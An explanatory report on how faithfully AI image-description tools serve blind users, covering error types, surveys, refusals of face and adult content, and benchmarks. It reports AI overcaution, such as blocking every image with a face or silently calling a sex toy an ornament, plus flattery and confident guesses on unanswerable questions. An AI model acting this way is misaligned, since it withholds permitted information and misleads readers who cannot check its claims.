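# Faithfulness of AI image descriptions for blind users: how to define, measure and train it

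## AI image description and the reader who cannot see the image

AI image description uses a machine-learning model to put the content of a picture into words. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people, who have no sight or too little to inspect an image reliably, use it to read letters and packaging, learn what is in a photograph a friend has sent, and tell which of two tins contains tomatoes. It means they need to ask family, colleagues and strangers for help much less often. But the model also makes mistakes, and when a description is fluent and specific but wrong, a blind reader often has nothing to check it against.

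The technology builds on screen readers and alt text. A *screen reader* is software that speaks on-screen text or sends it to a braille display, a device whose pins rise and fall to form braille characters. JAWS and NVDA are screen readers for Windows, Apple devices come with VoiceOver, and Android has TalkBack. A screen reader can speak only text, so it can't describe a photograph on a web page unless somebody has written *alt text*, a description attached to the image that the screen reader reads out. Many page authors never write any, and physical objects such as pill bottles and thermostats don't have it.

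### From human helpers to vision-language models

The first services to fill that gap relied on people. VizWiz, which university researchers presented in 2010, let a blind person photograph something, record a spoken question about it and get an answer from a paid online worker. Be My Eyes followed in 2015 with live video calls to sighted volunteers, and Aira offered similar calls to trained, paid agents. A human helper could ask the caller to turn a tin round, and could say when they couldn't read the label.

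In 2016, Facebook began to generate alt text that listed the objects a photograph probably contained. A year later, Microsoft released Seeing AI, an app that could caption a photograph in a short sentence. These captions gave little detail, and the reader could not ask follow-up questions. In 2023, Be My Eyes added Be My AI, which could describe a picture at length and then answer questions about it. It was built on OpenAI's GPT-4, a *vision-language model* (VLM). A VLM takes images and text as input and produces text; some papers call it a multimodal large language model. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) noted that earlier studies of scene description apps had covered only those with remote sighted assistants. They asked 16 blind and low-vision (BLV) people to keep a diary of using an AI app for two weeks.

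By late 2026, AI image description had moved from specialist apps into the phone itself. Apple (2026) announced in May that VoiceOver would give more detailed descriptions of images anywhere on the system, including scanned bills and personal records, and that users could press a button to ask about whatever the camera had in view. The image descriptions arrived with iOS 27 in September. In *勝手に選出👑iOS 27の便利な新機能Top3*, LUCA (2026), a blind VoiceOver user, ranked VoiceOver's new image and screen recognition first among the release's features and was most grateful for a command that saves the generated description as the photograph's label. The command is convenient, but if the saved description contains an error, the reader will hear it again every time they return to the picture.

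Google's Lookout app for Android identifies nearby objects through the camera. On 1 October 2026, Google added Guided Vision to Gemini Live, its conversational assistant. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Guided Vision describes the camera's view in real time and gives spoken directions, such as to pan right or step back, when it needs a better shot. Google developed it with Aira and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers, and users can open it from TalkBack. Microsoft's Seeing AI is still free on iPhone and Android.

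Smart glasses can describe a scene while leaving the user's hands free. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) describes a 16-year-old from Cairo, blind for five years, who followed a Kenyan safari through a running commentary in her Meta glasses. Her 20-year-old brother, who is also blind, built ScribeMe, the app behind the commentary, which has thousands of users in 140 countries. Many people use a general chatbot. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision screen reader users in the United States. All of them used a dedicated tool such as Be My AI or Seeing AI, and between them they had also used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

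Blind and low-vision (BLV) people still get help from human volunteers and staff. Be My Eyes (2026) counted a million BLV users and ten million volunteers in March. The service brought volunteer calls to Meta's glasses in September 2024 and has since added hands-free calls to trained service staff at companies such as Amtrak and Hilton.

The new phone features come with warnings. Apple tells people in its small print not to rely on VoiceOver where they could be harmed, for navigation, or for diagnosing or treating a medical condition. Keverenge similarly cautions that Guided Vision is no substitute for a white cane. Yet the advertised uses are very close to the excluded ones. For example, Keverenge lists reading tiny labels, many of which are on medicines, among the everyday tasks for Guided Vision.

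### How a model turns an image and a question into text

A VLM's image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers describing its visual features. Another component converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words, so that the patches and the words of the question form one long sequence. From this sequence the model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. For an image *v* and a question *q*, the probability of an answer made up of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is the product of the terms P(*w*ₜ | *v*, *q*, *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁), one for each word. Each word therefore depends on the image, the question, the words already chosen, and regularities that the model learned from text. These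 regularities are usually called the *language prior*, meaning what the model expects to be true from text alone, before it uses the image. If the digit on a box of tablets is blurred, and most boxes of that drug in the training data hold 8 mg tablets, "8 mg" may be the most likely continuation, and it will read exactly like a digit that the camera captured sharply. Nothing in the procedure makes the model stop when the image provides too little evidence. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) explains in lay terms that training favours the most likely response, which is different from judging whether there is enough information to respond at all.

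### Faithfulness and five ways to lose it

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a description contains only what the image supports, marks what is uncertain, and leaves out nothing the reader needs. A description can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a blind man photographs a box of tablets to find out what they are and how to take them. The strength printed on the box is 6 mg, and the pharmacist has added a sticker with the instruction to take the tablets with food. The man's thumb covers the month of the expiry date.

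A *fabrication* is a stated detail that is not in the image, such as a glass of water beside the box when there is no glass. A *misreading* is a detail that is in the image but is described incorrectly, such as 6 mg reported as 8 mg. The usual term in the literature is *hallucination*, which always includes fabrications and in many papers also includes misreadings, so comparing two hallucination rates safely requires knowing what each study counted.

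An *omission* is leaving out a visible detail that the reader needed, which here would be the sticker. Leaving out the grain of the table would not count. *Editorializing* is adding opinion, mood or interpretation that the reader did not ask for and that cannot be determined from the image, such as saying that the kitchen feels calm and well cared for.

*False confidence* means presenting a guess as fact. The description gives the expiry date as March 2028, although the thumb hides the month. Even if March is right, the description should have included a warning, because the man cannot tell a lucky guess from a date that the camera recorded. A team from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University tested 13 freely available models on the kind of questions visually impaired people ask, including some about images that did not contain enough information for an answer. Anders Søgaard,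 one of the lead researchers, told Hildebrandt that the hardest questions repeatedly got the most confident answers. The team presented the work in 2025, so the models are no longer current.

A better reply about the expiry date would have been that the month is not visible. Saying that a question cannot be answered from the image is called *abstention*. In a *refusal*, the model declines to describe something plainly visible because of a rule, such as one about faces or sexual content. Both leave the reader without an answer, but after an abstention he knows to move his thumb and retake the photo.

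To measure this, researchers break a description into *claims*, the smallest parts that can be true or false on their own, which some papers call atomic facts. *Precision* is the share of stated claims that are true, and *coverage* is the share of needed facts that the description states correctly. If the description of the tablet box makes ten claims and only the strength is wrong, its precision is 90%. The man needed the drug's name, its strength and the instruction about food, all of which the photograph showed. If the description gets the name right but the strength wrong and leaves out the food instruction, its coverage is one in three. A developer who looked only at precision would think well of a description that could lead to a wrong dose. Checking claims by hand is slow, so many studies use a *judge model*, a model that scores another model's output, but the judge can also make errors.

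*Plausibility* is how likely a description seems to be correct to someone who cannot see the image. A false description can be just as plausible as a true one. For example, 8 mg sounds as reasonable as 6 mg.

### What blind users report

The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a US non-profit organisation, has collected data on how much people use these tools and how often the errors harm them. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,735 adults in the United States, conducted between 1 July and 15 October 2025. All of them used AI at least occasionally, and 1,070 had a disability or health condition. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) analyses the answers about visual description separately. It starts with the 705 people who answered "yes" or "not sure" when asked whether they had used AI to turn pictures into text, then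 excludes 10 who skipped the later questions and 73 whose later answers showed that they did not use it. That left 622 users: 290 BLV people, 168 sighted people with other disabilities, and 164 people with no disability.

| | BLV users (290) | Sighted users (332) |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI description at least daily | 51% | 9% |
| Use it to read text | 93% | 60% |
| Use it to describe photographs | 78% | 42% |
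| Use it to describe scenes | 78% | 44% |
| Report an error that hurt them | 21% | 9% |

The published shares for daily, weekly and rarer use add up to 102% for BLV users and 110% for sighted users, so each set contains an error. The difference between 51% and 9% is large enough to hold despite these errors.

The last row represents 61 BLV people and 29 sighted people. If the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 7 to 18 percentage points, so chance would be a poor explanation. But the threshold for harm was low, because respondents were asked about mistakes that had hurt them "or made their life harder", which includes a wasted afternoon as well as an injury.

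Some of the cases were serious. One respondent had used AI to fill in tax forms that a screen reader could not handle, and would have filed them with serious mistakes if a person had not checked the information. Another asked for the directions on a tube of topical medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent saw at once that this was wrong, because a tube of cream does not contain tablets, and stopped using AI for such tasks, resolving to confirm them with a human instead. The error looks like a result of the language prior, since the sentence is an ordinary one for a medicine label, but nobody can be sure without the photograph. An instruction to apply the cream four times a day when the label said twice would not have sounded wrong.

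In a third case, from the parent report, Silverman and colleagues quote a blind or low-vision job applicant who had to reason from images in an automated test and used ChatGPT to find out what they showed. The descriptions kept changing, and the applicant thought this might be why they didn't get the job. The account doesn't make clear which description, if any, was right.

Hanuschock and Silverman offer two explanations for the gap in harm between blind and sighted users. BLV users cannot check a description against the image by eye, so errors that a sighted person would catch go on to cause harm. Some BLV users also rely on descriptions for higher-stakes material, such as financial and medical papers, which sighted users can usually read themselves. Both explanations are credible, but the survey cannot separate them or rule out a third, that the gap reflects how often people use the tools.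 Someone who uses a tool every day has far more chances to meet a harmful error than someone who uses it once a month, and the published figures do not break harm down by frequency of use. The survey therefore shows more harm per person among blind users, but does not establish whether they also face more harm per description.

A larger difficulty is that all of this is self-reported. To count as one of the 61, a person had to be harmed by an error and find out that the description was to blame. Someone who took the wrong dose, felt unwell and never connected the two would have answered "no". The count will therefore lean towards implausible errors, like the chewable cream, and errors that another person happened to catch. So 21% is the share of respondents who know that an error has hurt them. It doesn't measure how often descriptions are wrong, because that requires someone who can see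 the images to check them, as studies of everyday use have tried to do. The respondents were also not typical, since 40% of the full sample held a master's degree or a doctorate, and the survey closed before the 2026 phone features appeared.

Among users of AI image description, 59% of disabled users, a group that includes the BLV respondents, called it mostly accurate, against 52% of nondisabled users. For AI captions of speech the order was reversed, with 50% of disabled users and 59% of nondisabled users giving that rating. Silverman and colleagues take this as a sign that disabled people detect caption errors more easily than description errors. This inference is loose, because 473 of the 527 disabled caption users could hear, as could the nondisabled users, who rated captions more highly. Still, blind users reported the most harm from descriptions while belonging to the group that rated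 them more accurate, as one would expect if many errors pass unnoticed.

Dey and colleagues found that the blind people they interviewed were habitually sceptical of AI descriptions and tended to keep financial, medical and navigation questions for a person. The 26 blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (2024) had ways of checking descriptions, such as touch, a second app or a sighted acquaintance. But checking takes time, and people seldom do it unless something seems off. Dey and colleagues also point out that keeping AI for low-stakes questions requires the user to know beforehand which questions will matter. Their interviewees found checking easiest when they already knew the subject. One caught a wrong measurement that way, although the tool gave no hint of uncertainty. But people mostly ask for a description because they do not know what is there.

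Judging a description therefore takes two people. The man with the tablets is the best judge of whether the description was useful, because he knows why he took the photograph, what he knew already and how much detail he can stand to listen to. But he cannot check whether the strength was 6 mg. A sighted evaluator can read the strength off the photograph, but may never guess that the sticker mattered more to him than the colour of the box. A company that improves its product from users' ratings and complaints will hear that descriptions are too long or miss the point, but will seldom hear about errors such as a 6 misread as an 8, because users often cannot detect them.

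## Deciding what a description should say: fact, inference, opinion and omission

Someone has to decide what a description should contain before anyone can count its errors and omissions. That was easy for the tablet box, but most photographs reach a blind reader without such a clear purpose. Gonzalez and colleagues noted in 2024 that no standard had emerged for evaluating visual descriptions, so their diary study combined users' satisfaction and trust scores with researchers' accuracy scores.

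### The same photograph on three pages

You can say far more true things about any photograph than a reader would want to hear. A picture might show a woman in a yellow raincoat at the front of a small crowd on a wet street, holding up a hand-painted sign with her mouth wide open. Next to her, a grinning teenage boy holds an umbrella over them both. The company that made the coat might put the picture on its shopping page, a newspaper might print it with a story about library closures, and the woman's family might keep it in an album.

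| Where it appears | What the reader wants to know | A description that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping page | Whether to buy the coat | Bright yellow raincoat, knee-length, with a hood, two flap pockets and press studs down the front. It fits loosely on a woman of medium build. |
| News story | What happened, and why the editor chose this picture | About twenty people stand in a wet street with hand-painted signs. A woman at the front holds one that reads "Keep our library open". |
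| Family album | Who is there and what they are doing | Rosa at the front of the library march, holding up her sign. Sam is grinning beside her and holding an umbrella over them both. |

All three descriptions are accurate, and each leaves out most of the picture. If the shop used the newspaper's description, every claim would still be true, but the shopper would not learn whether the coat has a hood. An evaluator can measure precision from the picture and the description alone, but measuring coverage also requires a list of the facts that mattered to the reader, which differs for each page.

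Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, asked 28 BLV people in the United States what they wanted from image descriptions in seven kinds of source, including news sites, social media and online shops. The title comes from a participant's complaint that Facebook's automatic alt text listed a person, shoes and trees, which left her wondering whether the person was wearing anything else. For clothes, participants wanted the colour first, then details such as pockets and sleeve length, how the garment fitted, and the model's body shape. On news sites, they wanted to know what a picture was for. One said that a photographer might take 1,500 pictures of a protest and the website might use two, and asked, "Why did those two pictures get chosen?" On Facebook, they wanted to know who was in the picture, what they were doing and what their faces showed. Participants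 wanted a few things for every source, above all any text in the image.

The researchers recorded a need if even one participant mentioned it, so the study shows the range of what people want but not how many people want each thing. Some answers were guesses, because one of the seven sources was dating sites, which none of the participants had ever used.

The context includes the person's goal as well as the image's source. For *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) also interviewed 28 BLV people, this time pairing each source with a goal, such as learning something or looking for a gift. They asked what belongs in a "minimum viable description" for each pairing. Participants wanted some details in every situation, including people's identities and facial expressions, but wanted others, such as hair colour, only in some.

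Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, tested the effect of context by pairing each of 18 photographs with three Wikipedia articles. A picture of a church, for example, appeared with the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Paid online workers wrote descriptions for each pairing, and sixteen blind and low-vision people then rated 68 of these descriptions, with four raters for each. How easily the reader could imagine the picture (a coefficient of 0.42) and how relevant the details were to the article (0.44) predicted the overall rating about equally well. If context made no difference, ease of imagining the picture should have been enough to predict the rating. The raters could not check the descriptions against the photographs, so a description with false but relevant details could have scored well.

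The BLV raters also tended to prefer longer descriptions, while length made no difference to sighted raters. But the workers' descriptions averaged only about 25 words, so this is weak support for the long paragraphs that VLMs produce. Preferences also differ from person to person. In the 2020 interviews by Stangl and colleagues, one participant wanted as much detail as possible and would "rather be on sensory overload", while another no longer had time to hear that a bird was flying over the people.

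Official guidance leaves most of these choices to the author. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites, require a text alternative that serves the same purpose as the image, but they let authors mark purely decorative images so that screen readers skip them. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) summarises the advice as conveying the most important information that a viewer would get from the image and that the surrounding text does not already give. According to *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024), other guidelines encourage writers to be succinct and to consider how the page uses the image.

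This advice is sound for authors who know what blind readers want, but many do not. Mott, Tang and Cutrell (2023), in *Accessibility of Profile Pictures*, found mismatches between the alt text that sighted people would write for a profile picture and what screen reader users wanted to know. The advice also assumes that the image appears on a page. An app that receives a photograph from a phone's camera has no surrounding article, so its only evidence of the reader's purpose is their question, if they ask one. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), based on interviews with 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI, found that the app often failed to identify what they were trying to do.

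### How far to go beyond the visible

The designer of a description system must also decide how much it may conclude from a picture. A *visible fact* is something a sighted person could check by looking, such as the colour of Rosa's coat or the words on her sign. A *supported inference* is a conclusion that the picture makes much more likely than the alternatives. For example, the street is wet and the umbrella is up, so it is probably raining. An *unsupported inference*, such as that Rosa is Sam's mother or that she works at the library, fits the picture no better than several other explanations. An *opinion*, such as that yellow suits Rosa, is a judgement people could disagree on even if they agreed about everything in the picture.

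OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the model behind Be My AI, calls the third group "ungrounded inference", meaning conclusions that neither the image nor the accompanying text justifies. Because accompanying text counts, a faithful description can call the woman Rosa if the album has her name under the picture, even though nobody could tell that from the photograph alone.

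Jones (2024), in *Picture Smart Challenges*, recalled that an AI described the crowd in a concert photograph as singing along. Jones knew the band had been playing an instrumental and suspected the people were cheering. An open mouth looks much the same in a still photograph whether someone is singing, cheering or shouting, and at a concert the language prior would favour singing.

A rule to describe only what is visible would have prevented this error, and many blind readers want something close to it. *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Lundgard and Satyanarayan that compared what blind and sighted readers wanted from descriptions of graphs. Sighted readers liked a story about the data, but blind and low-vision readers strongly disliked "subjective interpretations, contextual information, or editorializing", because they wanted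 to interpret the data themselves. Graphs are a special case because a reader who has the numbers can interpret them. A reader who is told the position of a person's eyebrows may find it much harder to work out the expression.

The rule is also difficult to apply because ordinary nouns already contain inferences. Anyone who calls Rosa's coat a raincoat is inferring that it keeps out water. If a child draws a lopsided oval with four lines underneath, a description limited to what is visible would mention only those shapes, but a blind parent wants to hear that it is probably a dog. *Deploying an AI-Powered Mobile Tool to Support Connection Through Creative Visual Interpretation* (2026), a study of families with blind parents and sighted children, notes that AI tools for blind and low-vision people have focused on objective description and neglected creative material such as children's art.

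Mood is another test of the rule, and the word covers two things. One is the atmosphere of the whole picture. In September 2023, Redmond, who works for the charity Vision Ireland, published a Be My AI description of a young man beside a lake. It covered the man's clothes, a small boat, the trees and some misty mountains, then ended: "The overall atmosphere of the picture is peaceful and scenic." A reader who has just heard about the calm water and the mist can judge the mood without being told, so the last sentence is editorializing.

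The other kind of mood is what a person in the picture seems to feel, and readers often want help with this. Hanuschock and Silverman report that survey respondents' uses for AI description included identifying people's mood or emotions. A participant in the 2020 interviews wanted to know whether people in Facebook photographs were smiling or smirking. Calling an expression a smirk is partly an interpretation, but "smiling" alone would leave out the difference that a sighted friend noticed. A careful description would first mention what is visible, a smile on one side of the mouth with a raised eyebrow, and then add that the expression looks mischievous.

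### Race, gender, age and disability

A photograph can show skin tone, hair, clothes and a white cane, but not how a person identifies. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were people of colour, non-binary, transgender, or more than one of these. Nineteen knew of times when other people had misrepresented their race or gender, and 13 of those 19 said it had harmed them significantly.

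Participants wanted describers to use the words that the photographed person uses for themselves. When the describer can't find out what those are, 24 of the 25 participants preferred concrete details of appearance to identity labels. The describer would mention skin tone and hairstyle without assuming a race, clothing and accessories without assuming a gender, and a cane or guide dog without assuming a disability. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a photograph of someone in a face mask walking down a street with a cane. If the describer knows how the person identifies, the description can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person". If not, it can begin "a person with darker skin". For friends, the name Leila may be enough.

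Some participants saw problems with this approach. One found "medium skin tone" ambiguous and asked, "If you don't have color perception, what does that mean?" Others worried that sorting people into light and dark encourages colourism, prejudice based on shade of skin. Two thought that sighted describers should share the conclusions they draw about someone's identity, because withholding them gives blind people less information than everyone else gets.

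Participants were similarly split over how often to mention appearance at all. Nineteen considered it extremely important when a conversation was about identity. One of them, a Black deafblind man, had disagreed online with an activist without knowing she was a woman, and she told him he was behaving like a typical man talking to a woman. But some participants feared that always including race would give it more prominence than a sighted viewer does. Some also said that people assume everyone is white and nondisabled unless told otherwise. Mentioning skin tone only when it is dark would reinforce that assumption, so a system should apply the same practice to everyone in the picture.

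AI descriptions have often gone well beyond appearance. In the comments under *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023) on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, one user posted a description of a man and a woman. According to the description, he appeared to be of Caucasian descent and she of East Asian descent, "possibly Chinese, Korean, or Japanese". It ended, "They make a lovely multicultural couple." Their skin tones are visible, their ancestry is an inference, and "lovely" is an opinion. The app may also have guessed that they were a couple. Another user nevertheless called it a lovely description, and the person who posted it had been testing whether the app could pick out Asian people in photographs. Some readers want this information and are content to receive it as a guess.

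The main danger in describing age is too much precision. In the study by Bennett and colleagues, one participant who is neither a man nor a woman had tried Seeing AI on several self-portraits. Its descriptions ranged from a happy 35-year-old woman to a happy 50-year-old man. A face may be enough to justify "probably middle-aged" but not a specific number.

Mentioning a disability in the question can also distort a description. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this by asking a model to describe a person, then asking again with the added remark that the person may have a particular disability. A judge model compares the two descriptions and looks for stereotypes or unwarranted assumptions in the second. The judge model does not receive the image, so it could mistake a real detail that the first description missed, such as a hearing aid, for an assumption.

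The 25 participants interviewed by Bennett and colleagues disagreed about whether AI should describe race, gender and disability at all. Six favoured releasing such features, and one explained, "I favor something rather than nothing," a view many users since may share. Nine opposed release at the time but hoped it would become possible, and ten remained sceptical. The researchers advised against AI descriptions of people's appearance and suggested using automation to help human writers instead. The first author recruited this small sample mainly through leaders of activist groups, and the interviews took place before VLMs reached blind users. Better models may make fewer mistakes about hair or clothing, but they still cannot detect how a stranger identifies. They also don't give the stranger a say in the description, which 24 of the 25 participants considered essential.

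### AI as a mirror

Blind people have long asked sighted friends and relatives to check their appearance. *BlindSpot*, a paper on an AI mirror for facial hygiene, cites research in which blind people described these helpers as their mirrors. VLMs can now do some of this checking in private. *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind* summarises an article about the experience that the blind journalist Milagros Costabel wrote for the BBC's website. The head of Envision, which makes an app of this kind, told her he was surprised by how many customers used it for their make-up or to coordinate their outfits, and that their first question was often how they looked.

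Costabel used Be My Eyes while applying skin-care products. The app's feedback was that her skin did not look like an almost perfect example of reflective skin. The feedback also presented an opinion as fact, stating that with a less elongated jaw her face might look more like "what is objectively considered beautiful in your culture".

One of her interviewees, a blind man of 20, had used AI to choose photographs for a dating profile. The descriptions did not match what he believed about his hair colour and facial expressions, and he said this can make a person feel insecure. Hair colour is mostly a matter of fact, so the model may have misread it. He could not tell whether the model or his own idea of himself was wrong.

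Psychologists worry that such assessments could contribute to depression and anxiety. Helena Lewis-Smith, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, told Costabel that AI lets blind people compare themselves with descriptions of other people and with what the AI might consider a perfect version of themselves. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence so far consists of personal accounts, which can't establish how common the harm is or whether it outweighs the benefit of getting dressed without help. Costabel's interviewees found the experience empowering as well as disorienting.

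Verdicts can also err towards flattery. Redmond jokingly asked Be My AI whether the young man by the lake, named David, was a fine specimen of a man. It answered yes, adding that he "appears to be well-presented and has a pleasant demeanor". The wording of the question may have produced the compliment. A reader who gets praise in one exchange and criticism of their jaw in another cannot tell how far to trust either. Participants in the 2020 interviews were more willing to ask for a subjective view if they knew the describer, and one did not want "a third party" to call anyone handsome or beautiful. Readers can allow for the taste of someone they know, such as a sister who likes loud colours, but they do not know whose taste a VLM's opinion reflects.

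Refusing to give any judgement would deny blind people something that sighted people get at a glance. Many questions about appearance have a large factual part, and the answer should start with those facts, such as toothpaste on the collar, a shirt buttoned wrongly or foundation that stops at the jaw. Whether clothes match depends on convention. A useful reply might be that the jacket is navy and the trousers are black, and that some people would see this as a mistake while others wear the two together on purpose. The user can then decide which opinion matters for a job interview or an evening with friends.

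### Refusals as omissions

If a model declines to describe a face, the reader misses the same information as if the model had overlooked it, but a company chose the omission, usually to protect somebody else. The first big dispute over such omissions was about faces. In July 2023 the New York Times reported that Be My AI had stopped giving Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in New Zealand, information about people's faces, in a story the Deccan Herald reprinted as *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. In September, Redmond and his colleagues found that the app had gone from blurring faces to blocking any image that contained one. That made it useless for many family photographs, and there were angry arguments in blind users' Facebook groups.

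On 18 September the app's makers sided with the users in a statement, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (Be My Eyes, 2023), and attributed the problem to OpenAI's privacy precautions. They distinguished identifying people, which raises difficult legal questions, from describing their faces, which blind people need to check their own appearance or enjoy family pictures. Face descriptions came back the next day. A week later OpenAI said it was designing safeguards so that Be My AI could describe faces without naming anyone. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. It also refused most requests about sensitive traits, because of the risk of bias.

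The rules protect people who never agreed to an analysis of their faces. Redmond had once received a person's name without asking for it, so the risk was real. He compared the dispute to the one over guide dogs in taxis, where society has decided that a blind passenger's right to travel with the dog outweighs the driver's objection to animals. He wrote that society and the law had not yet decided the question for faces. The comparison works better for description than for identification, because a sighted passer-by can see that a stranger has a beard but usually cannot find out the stranger's name by looking.

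Blocked adult content caused a second dispute. One AppleVis user asked for more detail about a photograph of his wife in a bikini, and the app declined out of respect for her privacy. His wife, who was listening, laughed and said she would not have posed on a beach if she had wanted privacy. Another user got a sensitive-content warning instead of a description of a graduation ceremony. Some commenters argued that blind adults should have access to everything sighted adults can see. Others replied that nobody would ask a Be My Eyes volunteer to describe such pictures. That is also an argument for letting AI describe them, and one commenter said an AI tool would be the more comfortable choice.

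In the most worrying case, a user photographed a glass sex toy, and the app called it a glass ornament and would not describe its shape. Someone who did not already know what the object was would have been misled, with no sign that a rule was involved. After an open refusal, the reader at least knows that something is missing and can ask elsewhere.

Complaints continued after face descriptions returned. In February 2025 a user commenting under AppleVis' *New AI app for describing images and video* asked whether running a model on the developer's own computer would make its descriptions less censored. Another explained that this would often fail, because model developers train the restrictions into the model. In the AFB's 2025 survey, a sighted respondent with a physical disability accepted parental controls but wanted to be able to have "virtually any photo described". Policies also vary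 between products. Be My AI's safeguards were meant to prevent it from naming people, whereas *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind* lists recognizing specific faces among the functions of smart glasses.

### A working rule for content

Blind readers disagree about how much inference and opinion they want, but one format is compatible with most of their preferences. A description should answer the reader's question first, label any inference, give opinions only on request, and briefly state what it leaves out. Suppose Rosa's brother, who is blind, asks what she is doing in a photo from the family album. A good reply would be, "Rosa is holding up a sign that reads 'Keep our library open'. Her mouth is wide open, so she is probably shouting or singing. Sam is next to her with an umbrella. I haven't described their clothes, the crowd or the other signs." If he then asks whether it is a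 good picture of her, the reply should give an opinion and the reasons for it.

When the user hasn't asked a question, the purpose of the description has to come from the page the image appears on. If there is no page either, the description can start with what Stangl and colleagues' participants wanted in almost every context: the people, the main objects, what is happening and any text.

The first step needs an exception for facts that would probably change what the reader does next. A description should include these even if the reader didn't ask for them. For example, someone who asks what colour a shirt is shortly before leaving for work would also want to hear about the coffee stain on the front. Applying this exception requires a system to predict what would matter to the reader, and its predictions will sometimes be wrong.

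Labels and lists of omissions also take time to listen to. A description should include "probably" when the alternative is realistic, as when someone could be shouting or singing, but not before every noun that involves some inference. The list of omissions should name kinds of content and fit into one sentence. If a company's rule caused an omission, that sentence should mention the rule so the reader knows to ask a person or try another app.

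## Choosing test images and questions that match real use

A model's score for faithfulness depends heavily on which pictures the developer tests it on. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* that images from the web have already passed a human check, because somebody thought them worth uploading. A blind person photographing a tin cannot see that the label faces away from the camera or that a finger covers the flavour. Models make many more errors on photographs like that, so a test on web images overstates how reliable the descriptions will be for blind users.

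### Pictures and questions from blind people

Gurari and colleagues built the best-known alternative from the photographs and spoken questions that blind people had sent to VizWiz. Over four years from May 2011, its phone app received 72,205 questions from 11,045 people, who agreed to share about two-thirds of the questions anonymously. The researchers replaced the recordings with transcripts so that nobody could recognise a voice, and removed anything that might identify or embarrass someone. They then collected ten new answers from online workers for each of the 31,173 remaining questions.

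The workers could also reply that a picture was too poor to use or did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the replies said one of these things. Examples include pills too blurred to name and an expiry date that the photograph did not show. A test made only of answerable questions would leave out more than a quarter of these requests and favour a model that always guesses. The ten answers also show how far sighted people agree. When the researchers scored individual workers against the other nine, the average was 75%, so a model that scores 75% on VizWiz does about as well as a person by that measure.

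VizWiz lacks many of the images where a wrong description could harm blind users most, because its privacy filter removed prescriptions, financial statements, addressed letters and any picture showing part of a face. Two-thirds of its answers are a single word, which suits the most common question, "What is this?", but gives an evaluator little help in checking a paragraph-long description. The images are also single photographs taken with phones from the early 2010s.

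Someone walking towards a crossing or feeling for a dial needs answers about a changing view. *EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,329 clips, averaging 40 seconds, from videos that blind creators posted on platforms such as Bilibili and TikTok. Its 5,311 questions range from which floor a lift has reached to whether it is safe to cross the street. GPT-4o, the best of the 16 models tested, answered 59.3% correctly, compared with 87.4% for people.

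Blind people came up with only about one in six of EgoBlind's questions. The researchers took 541 from the videos, and blind volunteers contributed about 300 more. GPT-4o drafted the rest while playing a blind user. Sighted reviewers kept 5,080 of its 16,560 drafts, after editing most of those, and 111 blind volunteers rated how likely someone would be to ask each question in a sample. The footage is probably unrepresentative too, because people who publish videos of their lives likely film better than most and leave out failed attempts.

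*PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) audited EgoBlind's reference answers. Many answers about navigation, tools and safety left out what the person needed to act, such as where an object was in relation to them. The researchers used AI models to rewrite the weak answers, and four reviewers checked the results against the videos. They also asked the questions without the video, a check that other test builders should copy. Three models trained on the dataset still got 27% to 31% right, presumably because many questions have yes-or-no or predictable answers. The best of 12 models without that training scored 54.35% with the video, and some of that score may also have come from guessing.

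In *VisAssist*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked visually impaired volunteers to film 13,413 short videos and speak their own questions. Most of the text in the videos is Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.36 out of 5 when the necessary detail was visible, and 2.48 when the camera was too far away to show it. *VIABench*, a collection of 761 videos that blind people recorded or shared, adds a task in which the model must warn the user about a hazard before it happens.

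The answer was visible in 90% of the VisAssist videos, but only about 71% of the VizWiz questions were answerable. In EgoBlind, "I do not know" makes up about 11% of the answers. Volunteers who film for a dataset may choose easier subjects than people who need help, and an app's users may differ from both. A developer therefore has to measure the share of unanswerable questions among the app's own users instead of taking it from a public dataset.

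### What people ask about products, and which errors they notice

Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked 86 BLV people how they used AI to identify household products before building a test on those products in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. All lived in the United States, used a screen reader and regularly used at least one AI tool to describe images. To identify products, 77% used Be My AI, 70% Seeing AI, 51% the captions built into their screen reader and 38% ChatGPT.

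About two-thirds would mostly use AI alone to read a food label or identify a toiletry or an unknown item at home. 39 people (just over 45%) would do so for a medication label, although several of the tools warn against it. Only 28% would do so for an expiry date.

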